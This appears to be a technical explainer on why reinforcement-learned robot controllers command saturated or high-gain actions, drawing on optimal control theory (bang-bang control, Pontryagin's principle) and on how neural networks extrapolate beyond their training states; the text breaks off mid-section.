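# Why reinforcement-learned policies produce extreme actions at the edges of training

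## What a learned controller is and what counts as an extreme action

Reinforcement learning methods train a controller by trial and error. A program tries out commands, receives a score after each one, and gradually shifts toward the commands that bring a higher total. Engineers use these methods to make simulated and real machines walk, fly and handle objects. The resulting controllers have a reputation for rough behaviour. They often command the most their motors can deliver, or change their commands greatly when a sensor reading changes only slightly. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, call the preference for commands at the limits a "colloquially known phenomenon". Many people also suspect that the roughness gets worse in situations that training never covered.

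On a physical machine, extreme actions cost money and can hurt people. Torque in an electric motor rises roughly in proportion to current, and heat in the windings rises with the square of the current, so a motor produces about four times as much heat at full command as at half. Seyde and colleagues list energy use, maintenance and wear among the reasons to avoid hard switching on real robots, and add that it may cause overshoot when sensing is imperfect or the motors respond with a delay. An arm that repeatedly overshoots and swings back at full power is unstable, and a thrashing humanoid can injure people nearby. Still, full power is sometimes the right choice, as in bang-bang control, which uses only the two extreme commands.

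### A motor, an arm and a target angle

In a simple control task, a motor has to bring an arm to a target angle and hold it there. Fifty times a second, a computer reads the arm's distance from the target and its speed, then sends the motor a command between −1 (full torque one way) and +1 (full torque the other way). The readings are the *state*, s, and the command is the *action*, a. After each step, the training program computes a *reward*, r, such as minus the squared distance from the target, which is zero at best. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the whole attempt, usually with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, a little below 1, for each step of delay. The *policy*, π, is the learned function that maps the state to an action, and in current practice it is a neural network. These symbols are standard and appear, for instance, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*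 (Bista, 2026).

Many training methods learn a second network alongside the policy, called the *critic* or Q-function. Its output, Q(s, a), estimates the return that will follow if the motor executes action a in state s and the policy chooses every command after that. If the arm rests 30 degrees off target, a good critic gives a higher value to a command of −0.8, which starts the arm moving back, than to +0.8, which drives it further away. Training then adjusts the policy toward the commands that the critic rates higher, so the critic's errors carry over into the policy.

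Trial and error on hardware is slow and breaks things, so engineers often run it in a physics simulator and then copy the finished network to the robot. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial on learning from recorded data, describes this approach as pragmatic and often effective. On the robot, the network turns readings into commands fifty times a second, but its weights usually stay fixed and no reward corrects it. The real arm has friction, cable drag and delays that the simulator only approximates, and people bump into it, so it reaches states that the simulated arm never reached.

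### Why training corrects only the states it visits

The *training distribution* is the set of states and actions that occurred during training, together with their frequencies. A state or an action is *off-distribution* if it was rare or absent there. The reason this matters is visible in the policy gradient, the formula for the direction in which many methods change the policy's weights. In the form that Levine and colleagues give, leaving out a constant, it is

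∇J = E[ ∇ log π(a|s) · A(s, a) ], with s drawn from d(s) and a from π.

J is the expected return, d(s) is the share of time the policy spends in state s, and A(s, a) estimates how much better than usual the action turned out. The expression averages over visited states. If the simulated arm always starts within 60 degrees of the target and never swings past 90, then an angle of 150 degrees has zero weight, and the policy's commands there cannot affect J.

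Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, made the same point about states that are merely rare, writing that the objective is "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states". They built a two-state problem in which learning in one state reduced visits to the other from 20 percent of the time to as little as one ten-millionth, so that learning in the second state nearly stopped. The arm has a milder form of this problem. An untrained policy swings it everywhere, while a half-trained one already keeps it near the target, so the policy may have received its last useful correction at large angles long before training ended.

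The commands at those neglected angles still change during training, because a neural network uses the same weights for every input. An update computed at 5 degrees also moves the output at 150. Tang and Berseth (2024) call this churn in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*. They show that, to a first approximation, the change at a state outside the update equals the learning signal at the state inside it, multiplied by a factor for how similarly the two outputs depend on the weights. Neither factor depends on whether the new command at 150 degrees is any good. In a typical run of DQN, an algorithm that learned to play Atari games, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10 percent of all states, according to *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022).

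So training shapes the policy's output in unvisited states without testing it there. *XQCfD* (2026) calls the predictions of neural networks outside their data "undefined", which is fair, but an undefined prediction need not be large. The untested command at 150 degrees might be +1, close to zero, or −1, which could well be correct. Whether networks tend to produce large outputs in such states needs a separate argument.

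### Saturation and gain

*Saturation* means an action at or very near the limit of the allowed range. The threshold for "very near" varies. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) mostly count an action as near the limit if it lies within 5 percent of the full range from either end, which for the arm means a command of 0.9 or more in either direction.

*Gain* is the size of the derivative of the action with respect to the state, or how much the action changes when the observed state changes slightly. A Lipschitz constant is an upper bound on the gain over a region of states.

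The two quantities are connected through the function that keeps commands within range. A common design has the network compute an unrestricted number u and then squash it with a = tanh(u), a curve that is steep in the middle and flattens out toward −1 and +1. Suppose the arm is at rest at a distance of x radians from the target, and the network has learned u = −kx for some positive number k. Then

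a = −tanh(kx), and the gain is k(1 − a²).

The gain is k at the target, where the command is zero. It has dropped below a tenth of k when the command reaches 0.95 in size, and it is zero at the limit. With k = 2, the arm must be 52 degrees off target before the command reaches 0.95, and a sensor error of half a degree at the target moves the command by less than 0.02. With k = 100, the command reaches 0.95 at about one degree off target, and the same sensor error moves it by 0.70. The policy with k = 100 is therefore saturated in almost every state and has almost no gain in those states. Nearly all of its sensitivity is in a band about two degrees wide around the target, where the command switches sign and where a well-controlled arm spends most of its time.

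A policy can also have either saturation or high gain without the other. A policy that outputs +1 in every state is fully saturated but has zero gain, while one whose command ripples between −0.3 and +0.3 with every tenth of a degree has very high gain but never saturates. Saturation and gain therefore need to be measured separately.

### Three claims and what would support them

The claim that reinforcement-learned policies act extremely can mean three things. The policy may saturate in states that training visited often, which means it frequently commands the limit there. It may have high gain, so that small differences in the state produce large differences in the action, whether or not the state is familiar. Or its commands may grow larger or more abrupt once the state leaves the training distribution. This third meaning compares unvisited states with visited ones, and a policy that already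 saturates in nine out of ten visited states has little room to get worse.

Saturation inside training is the easiest to measure, by running the finished policy and counting the commands at or near their limits. Seyde and colleagues sorted the commands from 1,000 steps into eleven bins for each action dimension and looked at how many fell in the outermost bins. Training methods complicate the count by adding random noise to the commands for exploration, and enough noise will push commands to the limits by itself. He and colleagues dealt with this in a simulated walking task with 80 muscles. With the noise on, 89 percent of muscle commands lay within 5 percent of a limit. When they recomputed the commands in the same states with the noise set to zero, the figure was still 84 percent. The same noise around a mid-range command would have given 78 percent, so either the policy or the noise alone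 was enough to put most commands near a limit.

A single saturation figure is also weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. When He and colleagues drove the same skeleton with 14 motors instead of muscles, only about 9.5 percent of commands were near a limit, using a somewhat stricter threshold. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that 0.7 percent of commands exceeded 0.95 in size under one training method and 92 percent did under another, on the same humanoid maze task.

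To measure gain, one can differentiate the network at the logged states, or shift each reading by about the size of its sensor noise and record how far the command moves. The maximum matters as well as the average, because nearly all the sensitivity can lie in a narrow switching band like the one at k = 100. Logging how much the command changes from one step to the next is more convenient, but those changes depend on how fast the state is changing as well as on the gain, so a low-gain policy on a shaking machine also produces a jumpy record.

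Extreme actions in unvisited states are the hardest to establish, because the test requires states known to be absent from training, the size of the commands both there and in visited states, and some idea of the right command. Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, built artificial tasks that supply most of this. During training, every coordinate of the state lies between 0 and 1. The test states come from nested shells around that cube, out to twice its width, and the optimal action is available at every point. Across three standard algorithms, the agreement between the trained policy's action and the optimal one fell on average by 1.4 percent in the nearest shell and by 5.1 percent in the furthest.

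This gentle decline counts somewhat against the idea that policies produce extreme actions as soon as they leave the training states. But the score measures distance from the optimal action, not the action's size. Pleiss and colleagues also warn that the optimal policy may saturate far from the training states, in which case an extreme command is correct. Their tasks also leave out discontinuous dynamics, which matter for machines whose feet strike the ground.

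Most other tests report only whether the robot succeeded. *PPO vs. SAC* (2026) tested a dual-arm space robot on targets in an outer band, 3 centimetres deep, that was never sampled during training. Success fell from 78.6 to 68.6 percent for policies trained with the SAC algorithm and from 7.4 to 2.6 percent for those trained with PPO. These drops don't show whether the commands became extreme, because an arm can miss a target through commands that are too small as easily as through ones that are too large. The targets near the edge were also harder to reach with the hand at the right angle.

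*When Absolute State Fails* (2026) reports a failure closer to what people fear. When a real robot started outside the range of its training data, one learned policy made "dangerous movements" and the team halted the test. Two other policies, which received the robot's position in a different encoding, handled the same conditions. Without a log of the first policy's commands, we can't tell whether they were saturated or were moderate but in the wrong direction.

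### Unseen states and unseen actions

"Unseen" can describe either an action or a state. Suppose the arm's policy learns from the logs of a cautious operator, who never sent a command beyond 0.3 in either direction and never let the arm stray more than 60 degrees from the target. A command of −1 at 20 degrees is then an unseen action in a seen state. An arm at 150 degrees is in an unseen state, whatever the command. *Dealing with the Unknown* (2021) uses these terms. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) define an unseen action more precisely as one that the data never contain at a particular recorded state. They add that unseen states become a problem when the running policy can reach states missing from the data.

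Unseen actions cause harm during training, through the critic. The policy moves toward commands with high estimated value, but the estimates for untried commands are extrapolations. If the critic overestimates an untried command, the policy moves toward it. Unseen states have no effect during training if the method uses a fixed dataset and no learned model of the physics, because, as *A Simple Unified Uncertainty-Guided Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, such a method evaluates the critic only at recorded states. They cause harm after training, when the policy network has to turn an unfamiliar reading into a command. Showing that critics overrate unseen actions therefore does not establish that policies act extremely in unseen states.

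However, one does lead to the other. Mao and colleagues describe three ways a machine can end up in an unseen state: an unreliable unseen action takes it there, chance in the starting position or the dynamics does, or something such as wind or a person pushes it. Once there, poor commands can carry it further out. Levine and colleagues give a bound for a simple case, in which a policy learns to copy correct actions and errs with probability ε per step in states like those in its data. Over H steps, the expected number of mistakes can grow as H²ε if the data are fixed, but only as Hε if training also collects the states that the policy itself reaches. The arm takes 500 steps in ten seconds, so if ε is 0.001, that is 250 mistakes with fixed data and 0.5 with the added states, ignoring a constant factor. These are worst cases, and they count wrong commands regardless of size.

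States that a policy never saw in training can look ordinary. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) divide states into those a trained policy reaches by itself, those only some other policy would reach, and those no policy could reach in the training environment. An arm 150 degrees off target because another controller swung it there is in the second group. An arm moving faster than its motor could drive it, after a blow from outside, is in the third. They produced unreachable states by editing a copy of the video game Amidar, in which the player earns reward by travelling along the line segments of a board. When they filled in one segment before the start, the agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude, even though the change if anything left it closer to finishing the level. Joystick moves have no size, so the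 experiment shows that a policy can choose bad actions very close to the training distribution, but not whether a motor command in the same position would have been extreme.

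## When the largest possible command is the best one

A high saturation figure is a fault only if smaller commands would have worked better, and for many machines they would not. In the 1950s, mathematicians working on optimal control, the theory of how best to steer a system with known equations, proved that the fastest way to bring certain systems to a target is to use full command the whole way, which is called bang-bang control. Bellman, Glicksberg and Gross (1956) proved this in *On the “bang-bang” control problem* for bringing the state to zero in a fairly general class of systems that follow a linear differential equation. LaSalle extended the theory to linear systems whose coefficients change over time. LaSalle and Wan (1968) note in *Optimality and Strong Stability of Control Systems* that in *normal* systems, where each motor alone could steer the whole state, the fastest control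 is both unique and bang-bang.

A more general tool, the maximum principle, came out of the Cold War. According to *The Cold War and the Maximum Principle of Optimal Control* (Pesch and Plail, 2012), military planners on both sides wanted to know how to fly an interceptor into position in the least time. Magnus Hestenes, at the RAND Corporation, wrote an early version of the principle in 1950, but he assumed that the range of controls excluded its endpoints, so his version did not cover controls at the limit. Lev Pontryagin and his co-workers in Moscow included the endpoints and published their maximum principle in 1956. Two years later one of them, Vladimir Boltyanskii, showed that the principle is in general only a necessary condition, meaning that every best plan satisfies it but a plan that satisfies it may not be the best.

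### The marginal value of a push

Suppose a machine's state s changes according to

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)·a.

Here ds/dt is the rate of change of the state, f(s) is the part that happens without any command, such as an arm falling under gravity, and g(s) is what each unit of command adds. The action a lies between −1 and +1, as before. These dynamics are linear in the action, as they are for rigid robots with torque motors, where doubling a motor's torque doubles its contribution to the acceleration. Suppose also that the reward r(s) depends only on the state, with no penalty for using force.

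Pontryagin's principle adds a second list of numbers, the *costate* p, with one entry for each entry of the state. Each entry measures how much the total future reward would rise if that part of the state were slightly larger. For the arm, p contains the value of a little more angle and the value of a little more speed. The principle combines everything into a quantity called the Hamiltonian,

H = r(s) + p·(f(s) + g(s)·a),

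where the dot after p means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. H is the reward coming in now, plus the rate at which the current motion improves the future. At every moment, a best plan must use the action that makes H largest.

Only one term of H contains the action, namely p·g(s)·a. Write m for p·g(s), the costate times the effect of the input. This is the marginal value of pushing, or how fast future reward grows per unit of command. The task is then to make m·a as large as possible with a between −1 and +1, so

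a\* = +1 if m is positive, and −1 if m is negative.

The size of m doesn't affect the best command. The full command is best whether the marginal value is 0.001 or 1,000, because a smaller command would give up part of the gain. In a machine with several motors, each motor has its own m, and its best command doesn't depend on the others' commands at that moment. Liberzon (2011) uses this in his optimal control textbook to show that in normal linear systems, the fastest plan runs every motor at one of its limits except at the instants when it switches between them.

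The result still holds under several changes to the problem. A discount factor changes how p evolves over time but not which command is best for a given p. Seyde and colleagues note that a similar derivation works when random disturbances act on the machine. A cost proportional to the signed command doesn't prevent extreme commands either, because it only changes the slope of m·a. *Model Predictive Bang-Bang Controller Synthesis via Approximate Value Functions* (2024) derives a bang-bang law for dynamics and costs that are both linear in the action. A thruster that pushes in only one direction and burns fuel in proportion to its thrust fits this case, and its best command switches between off and full thrust.

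Reinforcement learning arrives at the same quantity by estimating value from experience. In *Temporal Difference Learning in Continuous Time and Space*, Doya (1995) built a controller from the derivatives of a value function and tested it on swinging up a pendulum with limited torque. Those derivatives are the costate, as Lee (2026) explains in the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*. In methods with a critic, the slope of Q(s, a) with respect to a takes the place of m. If that slope has the same sign for every command from −1 to +1, training moves the command to a limit.

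A trained network need not represent the costate to behave this way. In *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) studied policies with memory on a stabilization task and computed the optimal costates numerically for comparison. When trained for reward alone, most policies held no information about the costate in memory beyond what a linear readout of the state already provided. Without an action penalty, a policy only has to get the sign of m right to act well.

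### One metre, from rest to rest

A one-kilogram mass on a frictionless track has to move one metre, starting and ending at rest, with a force of at most one newton in either direction. Its state is its position and speed. The force directly changes only the speed, so m is the value of a little extra speed.

Liberzon solves the minimum-time version of this problem. The costate's position entry is constant because the laws of motion are the same everywhere on the track, so its speed entry changes linearly with time. That entry can cross zero at most once, so the force switches direction at most once. The fastest plan is full force forward for one second, which moves the mass half a metre and brings it to one metre per second, then full force backward for one second.

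If we measure value in seconds saved, m in this plan is 1 − t. At the start, an extra centimetre per second of speed would save a hundredth of a second. After 0.99 seconds it would save only a ten-thousandth, but full force is still best. Pushing the wrong way loses future reward at the rate 2|m|, so a wrong choice at that moment loses very little. A small error in a learned critic can therefore flip the command from one limit to the other while hardly changing the return, so training corrects the error only weakly.

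Written as a policy, the plan pushes the mass forward if x is below −½v|v| and backward if x is above it, where x is the position relative to the target and v is the velocity. *Analytic Solution of the Time-Optimal Control of a Double Integrator* (Romano and Curti, 2019) derives the solution step by step for any starting state. The policy is saturated everywhere except at the target. Its gain is zero on either side of the switching curve and unlimited on the curve, where a position error of a tenth of a millimetre can reverse the command. The task alone therefore produces both kinds of roughness, even without a network or training method.

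### Charging for force

Seyde and colleagues sort rewards into three types by how they penalize actions, and the lecture slides for Lehigh University's *ME 433* derive the matching control laws for linear systems. With no penalty, the best action is the sign of m. If the penalty is k times the absolute size of the action, the best action maximizes m·a − k|a|, so it is zero when m lies between −k and k and at full magnitude outside that range. Engineers call this pattern bang-off-bang. A penalty on the square of the action produces graded commands.

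Suppose the mass has four seconds instead of two. It needs some deadline, because a slower trip would otherwise always use less force. *Minimum fuel control of a second order linear process* solves this kind of problem, with a fixed time and a limit on the force, and finds bang-off-bang control in the general case. For the mass, the plan with the least total force pushes fully for 0.27 seconds, coasts for 3.46 seconds, and brakes fully for 0.27 seconds. The plan with the least squared force, which textbooks call the least-energy plan, starts at a force of 0.375 and falls in a straight line to −0.375.

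| Plan | Duration | Largest force | Share of time at the limit | Total absolute force | Total squared force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 2 s | 1 | 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Least absolute force | 4 s | 1 | 13% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Least squared force | 4 s | 0.375 | 0% | 0.75 | 0.19 |

Both penalties are integrated over the whole trip. A penalty on absolute force makes full commands rarer but leaves them just as large. Only a penalty on squared force makes them smaller, because it is small for weak forces and large for strong ones. Motor heating also grows with the square of the force, so the squared penalty is often more realistic.

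### How much a quadratic penalty can do

In reinforcement learning, the usual way to discourage large commands is to subtract c·a² from the reward, where c is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The best action then maximizes

m·a − c·a².

The slope of this expression is m − 2c·a, which is zero at a = m/(2c). The curve is a downward-opening parabola, so if its peak lies outside the allowed range, the best allowed action is the nearest limit. Hence

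a\* = m/(2c), clipped to the range from −1 to +1.

With c = 1, a marginal value m of 0.5 gives an action of 0.25. A marginal value of 5 would give 2.5, which exceeds the limit, so the action is 1. The action saturates once |m| reaches 2c, so the penalty prevents saturation only where the marginal value is small. Between the limits, the action changes by 1/(2c) per unit of m. A smaller penalty increases this gain and narrows the range of m over which the action is unsaturated.

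If the mass has less than about 2.45 seconds to make the move, the least-energy plan would exceed the one-newton limit at the start and end. With 2.2 seconds, the best plan within the limit holds full force for 0.31 seconds, ramps down to full braking over 1.59 seconds, and holds full braking for another 0.31 seconds. With exactly two seconds, the best plan is the same bang-bang plan as before, even though the objective still penalizes force.

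The m in the formula must come from solving the problem with the limits included. Solving the 2.2-second problem without a limit gives a plan that starts at 1.24 newtons, and capping that plan at one newton leaves the mass about five centimetres short of the target. *Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies* (2021) warns that this shortcut is not optimal for nonlinear systems, but the mass example shows that it can fail for a linear system too.

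Raising c until nothing saturates also shrinks commands that were already within the limit. If m reaches 5 somewhere, c has to be at least 2.5, and a state with m = 0.5 then gets a command of 0.1 instead of 0.25. This treats m as fixed, but in practice m changes with c, because the penalty alters the value of every future state. *Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies* describes the result as over-conservative, with much of the control range unused.

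That paper and the earlier *HJB Optimal Feedback Control with Deep Differential Value Functions and Action Constraints* (2019) instead use a cost that keeps the best action within range without clipping. One such cost gets steeper toward the limits and gives a\* = tanh(m/β), where β scales the cost. Many policy networks apply the same squashing function at their output. The command never reaches 1, but it is above 0.95 once m exceeds about 1.8β. As β shrinks toward zero, the policy becomes bang-bang again.

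### When m is zero, and when time comes in steps

The sign rule doesn't determine the command when m is exactly zero. If m is zero only for an instant, the command switches. If m stays at zero for a while, the plan contains a *singular arc*, where the best command may lie anywhere within the limits. Liberzon gives an example in which a quantity y has to fall from 1 to 0 as quickly as possible. It falls at the rate 1 − z², and the command controls how fast z changes. If z must start and end at zero, the only best command is zero throughout, since any other would move z away from zero and slow y's fall. The best policy never uses the limits, even though the problem doesn't penalize force and the dynamics are linear in the action.

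Singular arcs also appear in practical problems. Pesch and Plail describe Dmitry Okhotsimsky's 1946 solution for a rocket that must reach a given altitude with the smallest starting mass. The rocket begins at full thrust, then climbs along an optimal relation between speed and altitude, and ends with the engine off.

If the arm's reward is minus the squared distance to the target, and there is no gravity, friction or discounting, its task is a version of Fuller's problem, which Liberzon also describes. The best control is bang-bang with infinitely many switches in a finite time, and the intervals between them shrink in geometric progression. The switching curve is x = −0.445v|v|, whereas the fastest plan has a coefficient of 0.5. The arm therefore starts braking slightly too late to stop at the target, overshoots, reverses, and overshoots again by less. This repeated overshoot at full torque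 is also optimal if the reward is minus the plain distance, because the infinite switching appears for any power of the distance above roughly 0.35.

Rapid switching, or *chattering*, can occur even where the theory calls for a single switch. The lecture page *Time-optimal control* simulates a mass that starts one metre past the target, moving away at one metre per second. The force switches after about 2.2 seconds, as the theory requires. At about 3.5 seconds, when the mass has almost reached the target, the force switches again and then keeps switching very fast, because small numerical errors keep moving the state from one side of the curve to the other.

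A digital controller also holds each command for a fixed time, which the continuous theory ignores. At fifty commands a second, one step of full force changes the speed of the mass by 0.02 metres per second, so a policy restricted to +1 and −1 cannot hold it still. The fastest plan isn't always fully bang-bang either. Moving 99 centimetres would take 1.99 seconds in continuous time, which is not a whole number of steps, so the plan needs 100. At least one command has to be smaller than full force, because no sequence of 100 full pushes in either direction brings the mass to rest at exactly 99 centimetres. Seyde and colleagues point out that Pontryagin's principle doesn't carry over to discrete time without further assumptions, though they found the time steps in their own tasks short enough for the continuous theory to be a good guide. Their policies limited to the two extremes did about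 as well as ordinary ones on most of the benchmarks.

### Correct for which machine, and in which states

An action is optimal only for particular equations and a particular reward. If the readings from the track arrive 50 milliseconds late, the bang-bang policy switches after the mass has passed the switching point. The mass then reaches 1.05 metres per second and overshoots the target by about ten centimetres. The policy is correct for a machine without the delay, so training in a simulator that leaves out the delay rewards it. A robot can therefore behave roughly even in familiar states because the simulator or the reward was wrong.

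The theory also applies regardless of how often training visited a state. Pontryagin's principle holds along the best path from any starting state, and far from a target the choice of command often matters a great deal, so the best command there may well be at the limit. If an outside push leaves the arm moving faster than it ever did in training, full braking may be the correct command under the formula, while full torque in the direction of motion would be a serious error. Both commands are saturated, so telling them apart requires the sign of m in that state. The principle does not determine which of the two a trained network would give there, since that depends on how the network extrapolates.

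## What a policy network outputs in states it was never trained on

Outside the states that training covered, the output of the most common type of policy network continues roughly as a straight line.

### Straight lines beyond the data

Many policy networks are built from ReLU units. Each unit in the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the state moves away from the training data in a fixed direction, each sum changes at a constant rate, so each unit switches on or off at most once. After the last switch, every unit's output is either zero or changing at a constant rate, so the network's output also changes at a constant rate. Deeper networks have more switches, but still a finite number, so their output eventually changes at a constant rate too.

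Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that ReLU networks usually become nearly linear soon after inputs leave the training range. They trained networks to reproduce known functions, such as a quadratic, and then fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range, along directions leading away from the origin (the point where every input is zero). The lines always explained more than 99 percent of the variation. For a network with one hidden layer, they also proved that the slope in any direction approaches a fixed value, and that the difference from that value shrinks in inverse proportion to distance from the origin. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network that learns from squared error in infinitesimal steps, but the experiments showed the same pattern across ordinary widths, depths, learning rates and batch sizes.

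A ReLU policy network becomes linear far enough from its training states because of its architecture, however it was trained. The finding about how soon this happens may not apply as well to policies, because it comes from regression to fixed targets, which reinforcement learning doesn't have. Training probably doesn't put many bends in regions it never visits, but updates at visited states can still change the slope there.

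The slope outside the data depends on the data, so the network roughly continues the trend at the edge. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for this continuation to be correct: the target function must consist of straight pieces, and every bend must lie inside the training range. The absolute value function meets both conditions if the data include zero, and a ReLU network then extrapolates it with almost no error. A sawtooth with fifty teeth fails the second condition if the data cover only three of them.

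The fastest policy for the one-kilogram mass fails the first condition because its switching curve, x = −½v|v|, isn't straight. Suppose training covered speeds up to one metre per second and the network continues the curve along its tangent from there. At three metres per second, the mass needs 4.5 metres to stop, but the network switches to braking only 2.5 metres before the target. If the mass is 3.5 metres away at that speed, the network commands full force forward when it should command full braking. The mass then overshoots by about 2.5 metres, compared with one metre if it had braked at once.

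Other types of hidden unit help less than one might expect. Rocha and colleagues trained networks with 64 hidden units on x² for x between −3 and 3. Sigmoid units level off in both directions, and the output of the sigmoid network did flatten outside the data. But it flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the training targets never exceeded 9. GELU units, which are common in transformers, each level off on only one side. The trained GELU network grew without limit on both sides, because some of its units had positive input weights and others had negative ones. The same happened in 14 of 15 networks of various widths. Even with sigmoid units, a policy could still produce nearly maximal commands outside the data. If the value before squashing were 1 at the edge of the data and rose by a similar factor before levelling off, the command would rise from 0.76 to about 0.98.

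### From a growing value to the maximum command

Before tanh or a clip brings it into range, the raw output u of a ReLU network along a direction that leaves the data is approximately

u = u₀ + βt,

where u₀ is the value at the edge, t is the distance beyond it and β is the slope. The command tanh(u) exceeds 0.95 in size once u is beyond 1.83 in either direction, and a clipped command reaches the limit when u reaches 1. Any slope other than zero therefore produces the maximum command if the state moves far enough, and the sign of the slope determines which limit it is.

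In a machine with several motors, this also changes the proportions between their commands. Suppose two joints have raw outputs of 1 and 0.2 at the edge of the data, which give commands of 0.76 and 0.20. If both outputs grow tenfold, the commands become 1.00 and 0.96, so the second joint goes from getting about a quarter of the first joint's torque to getting nearly as much.

Suppose the arm's training produced the policy a = tanh(2s), where s is the angle in radians that the arm still has to cover, and that s never exceeded 0.5 (about 29 degrees) during training. At the edge of training, the command is tanh(1), or 0.76. At s = 3 (about 172 degrees), it is tanh(6), or 0.99999. The gain, which is the change in command per radian of s, falls from 2 at the target to 0.84 at the edge and about 0.00005 at s = 3. So linear extrapolation predicts more saturation but less sensitivity in distant states,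 and it can't explain a policy whose commands vary sharply between nearby states far from the training data.

Nothing in this example is specific to reinforcement learning. An engineer tuning a controller by hand might choose a = 1.5s and clip the result. That controller outputs 0.75 at s = 0.5 and reaches the torque limit at about 38 degrees. Full torque is also probably sensible when the arm is 172 degrees off target.

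The network in this example extrapolates perfectly, since its raw output is 2s for every s. Xu and colleagues proved that this happens, given enough data, when the target is linear and the training data extend from the origin in every direction. Training data for robots often don't extend in every direction.

### Readings that never varied in training

Suppose the arm has a second sensor, which measures the sideways tilt of its base in degrees. In the simulator the base was always level, so the tilt y was zero at every step, and tilt has no bearing on the right torque. Calling the angle still to cover x, suppose the finished policy is

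a = tanh(2x + 0.8y).

Training could correct the 2 but not the 0.8, because the update to a weight is the learning signal multiplied by the weight's input, and the input to the 0.8 was always zero. That weight therefore kept its random starting value. If the real base tilts by 4 degrees while the arm is at its target, the raw output is 3.2 and the command is 0.997, although the right command is zero. With a starting value of −0.8, the arm would have received nearly full torque in the opposite direction.

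A network trained by imitation would also respond to tilt this way, because the update is zero whatever the training objective, but a hand-tuned controller wouldn't, because the engineer would leave tilt out of the formula. The policy was also sensitive to tilt in states that training visited constantly, with a gain of 0.8 at the target. Shifting each reading slightly at the logged states would reveal this flaw, but training never included such shifts, so the flaw had no effect on the return.

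If a reading is stuck at a nonzero value, its weight changes during training, but the data don't determine where it ends up. If y is always 3, for example, the data determine only the sum of the constant term and 3 times the weight, and many combinations fit equally well. Xu and colleagues tested this with linear targets. Errors outside the data were much larger when one input was held constant, or when some inputs were restricted to negative values, than when the data covered all directions. A walking robot that only moved forward in training has a similar restriction, because its forward velocity was never negative. Missing combinations of inputs matter too. If an arm moved fast in training only when it was far from its target, the data include high speeds and small distances, but never together.

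How large is the leftover sensitivity? Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a lower bound for networks with one hidden layer that sort inputs into two classes. Let d be the number of inputs, ℓ the number of directions in which the data never varied, and k the number of hidden units, out of m, that are active at a given input. The slope of the output in the unvaried directions is then at least

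√(kℓ / 2md), with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16).

The bound is 0.25 when half the units are active and a quarter of the directions are unvaried. Under stronger conditions, one small change in those directions can provably flip the classification of many different inputs.

Both guarantees are weak for a typical robot. With 48 readings, 12 of which never varied, the first holds with a probability of at least 53 percent. The second requires more than 32 unvaried directions for every hidden unit, and the exact condition for a layer of 64 units requires tens of thousands in total. Both also concern classifiers rather than policies. But the underlying mechanism, a weight that receives no update, is the same for one unvaried reading as for thousands.

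Melamed and colleagues found two remedies, smaller starting weights and an L2 penalty, which pulls every weight toward zero at each update. The training data keep pushing useful weights back up, but a weight on a reading that never varied in training just keeps shrinking. If that weight shrinks from 0.8 to 0.08, the same tilt of 4 degrees produces a command of 0.31, which is still wrong but much less extreme.

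### What normalization does to a quiet sensor

Training programs often rescale each reading before it enters the network. They subtract the reading's average over the training data and divide by its standard deviation σ, so that degrees and volts end up on a similar scale. A reading that barely varied in the simulator has a tiny σ, and dividing by it magnifies any later change.

Suppose the simulated battery supplied 24 volts with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.01, and the real battery sags by half a volt. The rescaled reading is −50, but the network's inputs rarely left the range from −3 to 3 during training. Even a weight of 0.05 then shifts the raw output by −2.5, enough to move a command from zero to −0.99. Without rescaling, the same weight would shift the raw output by only −0.025. Near a command of zero, the policy's gain with respect to the actual voltage is the weight divided by σ,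 or 5 per volt.

Many programs clip the rescaled readings. With a limit of 5 in either direction, the battery reading moves the command only to −0.24. Clipping doesn't prevent saturation when the weight is large, because 0.8 times 5 is still enough to saturate the motor. It also makes a sag of 0.05 volts indistinguishable from one of 0.5 volts.

A reading that never varied during training causes a bigger problem. Subtracting the average always gives zero, even if the original reading was 24 volts, so training never updates its weight. Its standard deviation is also zero, so the program has to add a small number to avoid dividing by zero. If that number is 0.0001, a later drop of half a volt becomes −5,000. The weight, which is still random, then multiplies that input, with only the clip to limit the effect. This follows from arithmetic, but measurements of how often it causes trouble on real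 robots are hard to find.

### Networks that settle on a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) observed in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to move toward a single constant. This constant was often near the best guess possible without looking at the input, which is the average training target for a network trained on squared error and the overall frequency of each class for a classifier. The finding is close to the opposite of the results so far, which suggest that networks become extreme when the input is unfamiliar.

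The evidence comes from eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews, with both convolutional networks and transformers. The researchers tested the trained networks on changed inputs, such as blurred faces, sketches of familiar objects, and skin photographs from other countries. To score how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training set. Scores range from 0.5, when the classifier couldn't tell them apart, to 1, when it always could. They then measured the distance between the networks' predictions and the constant. Across three kinds of training objective, this distance generally fell as the score rose.

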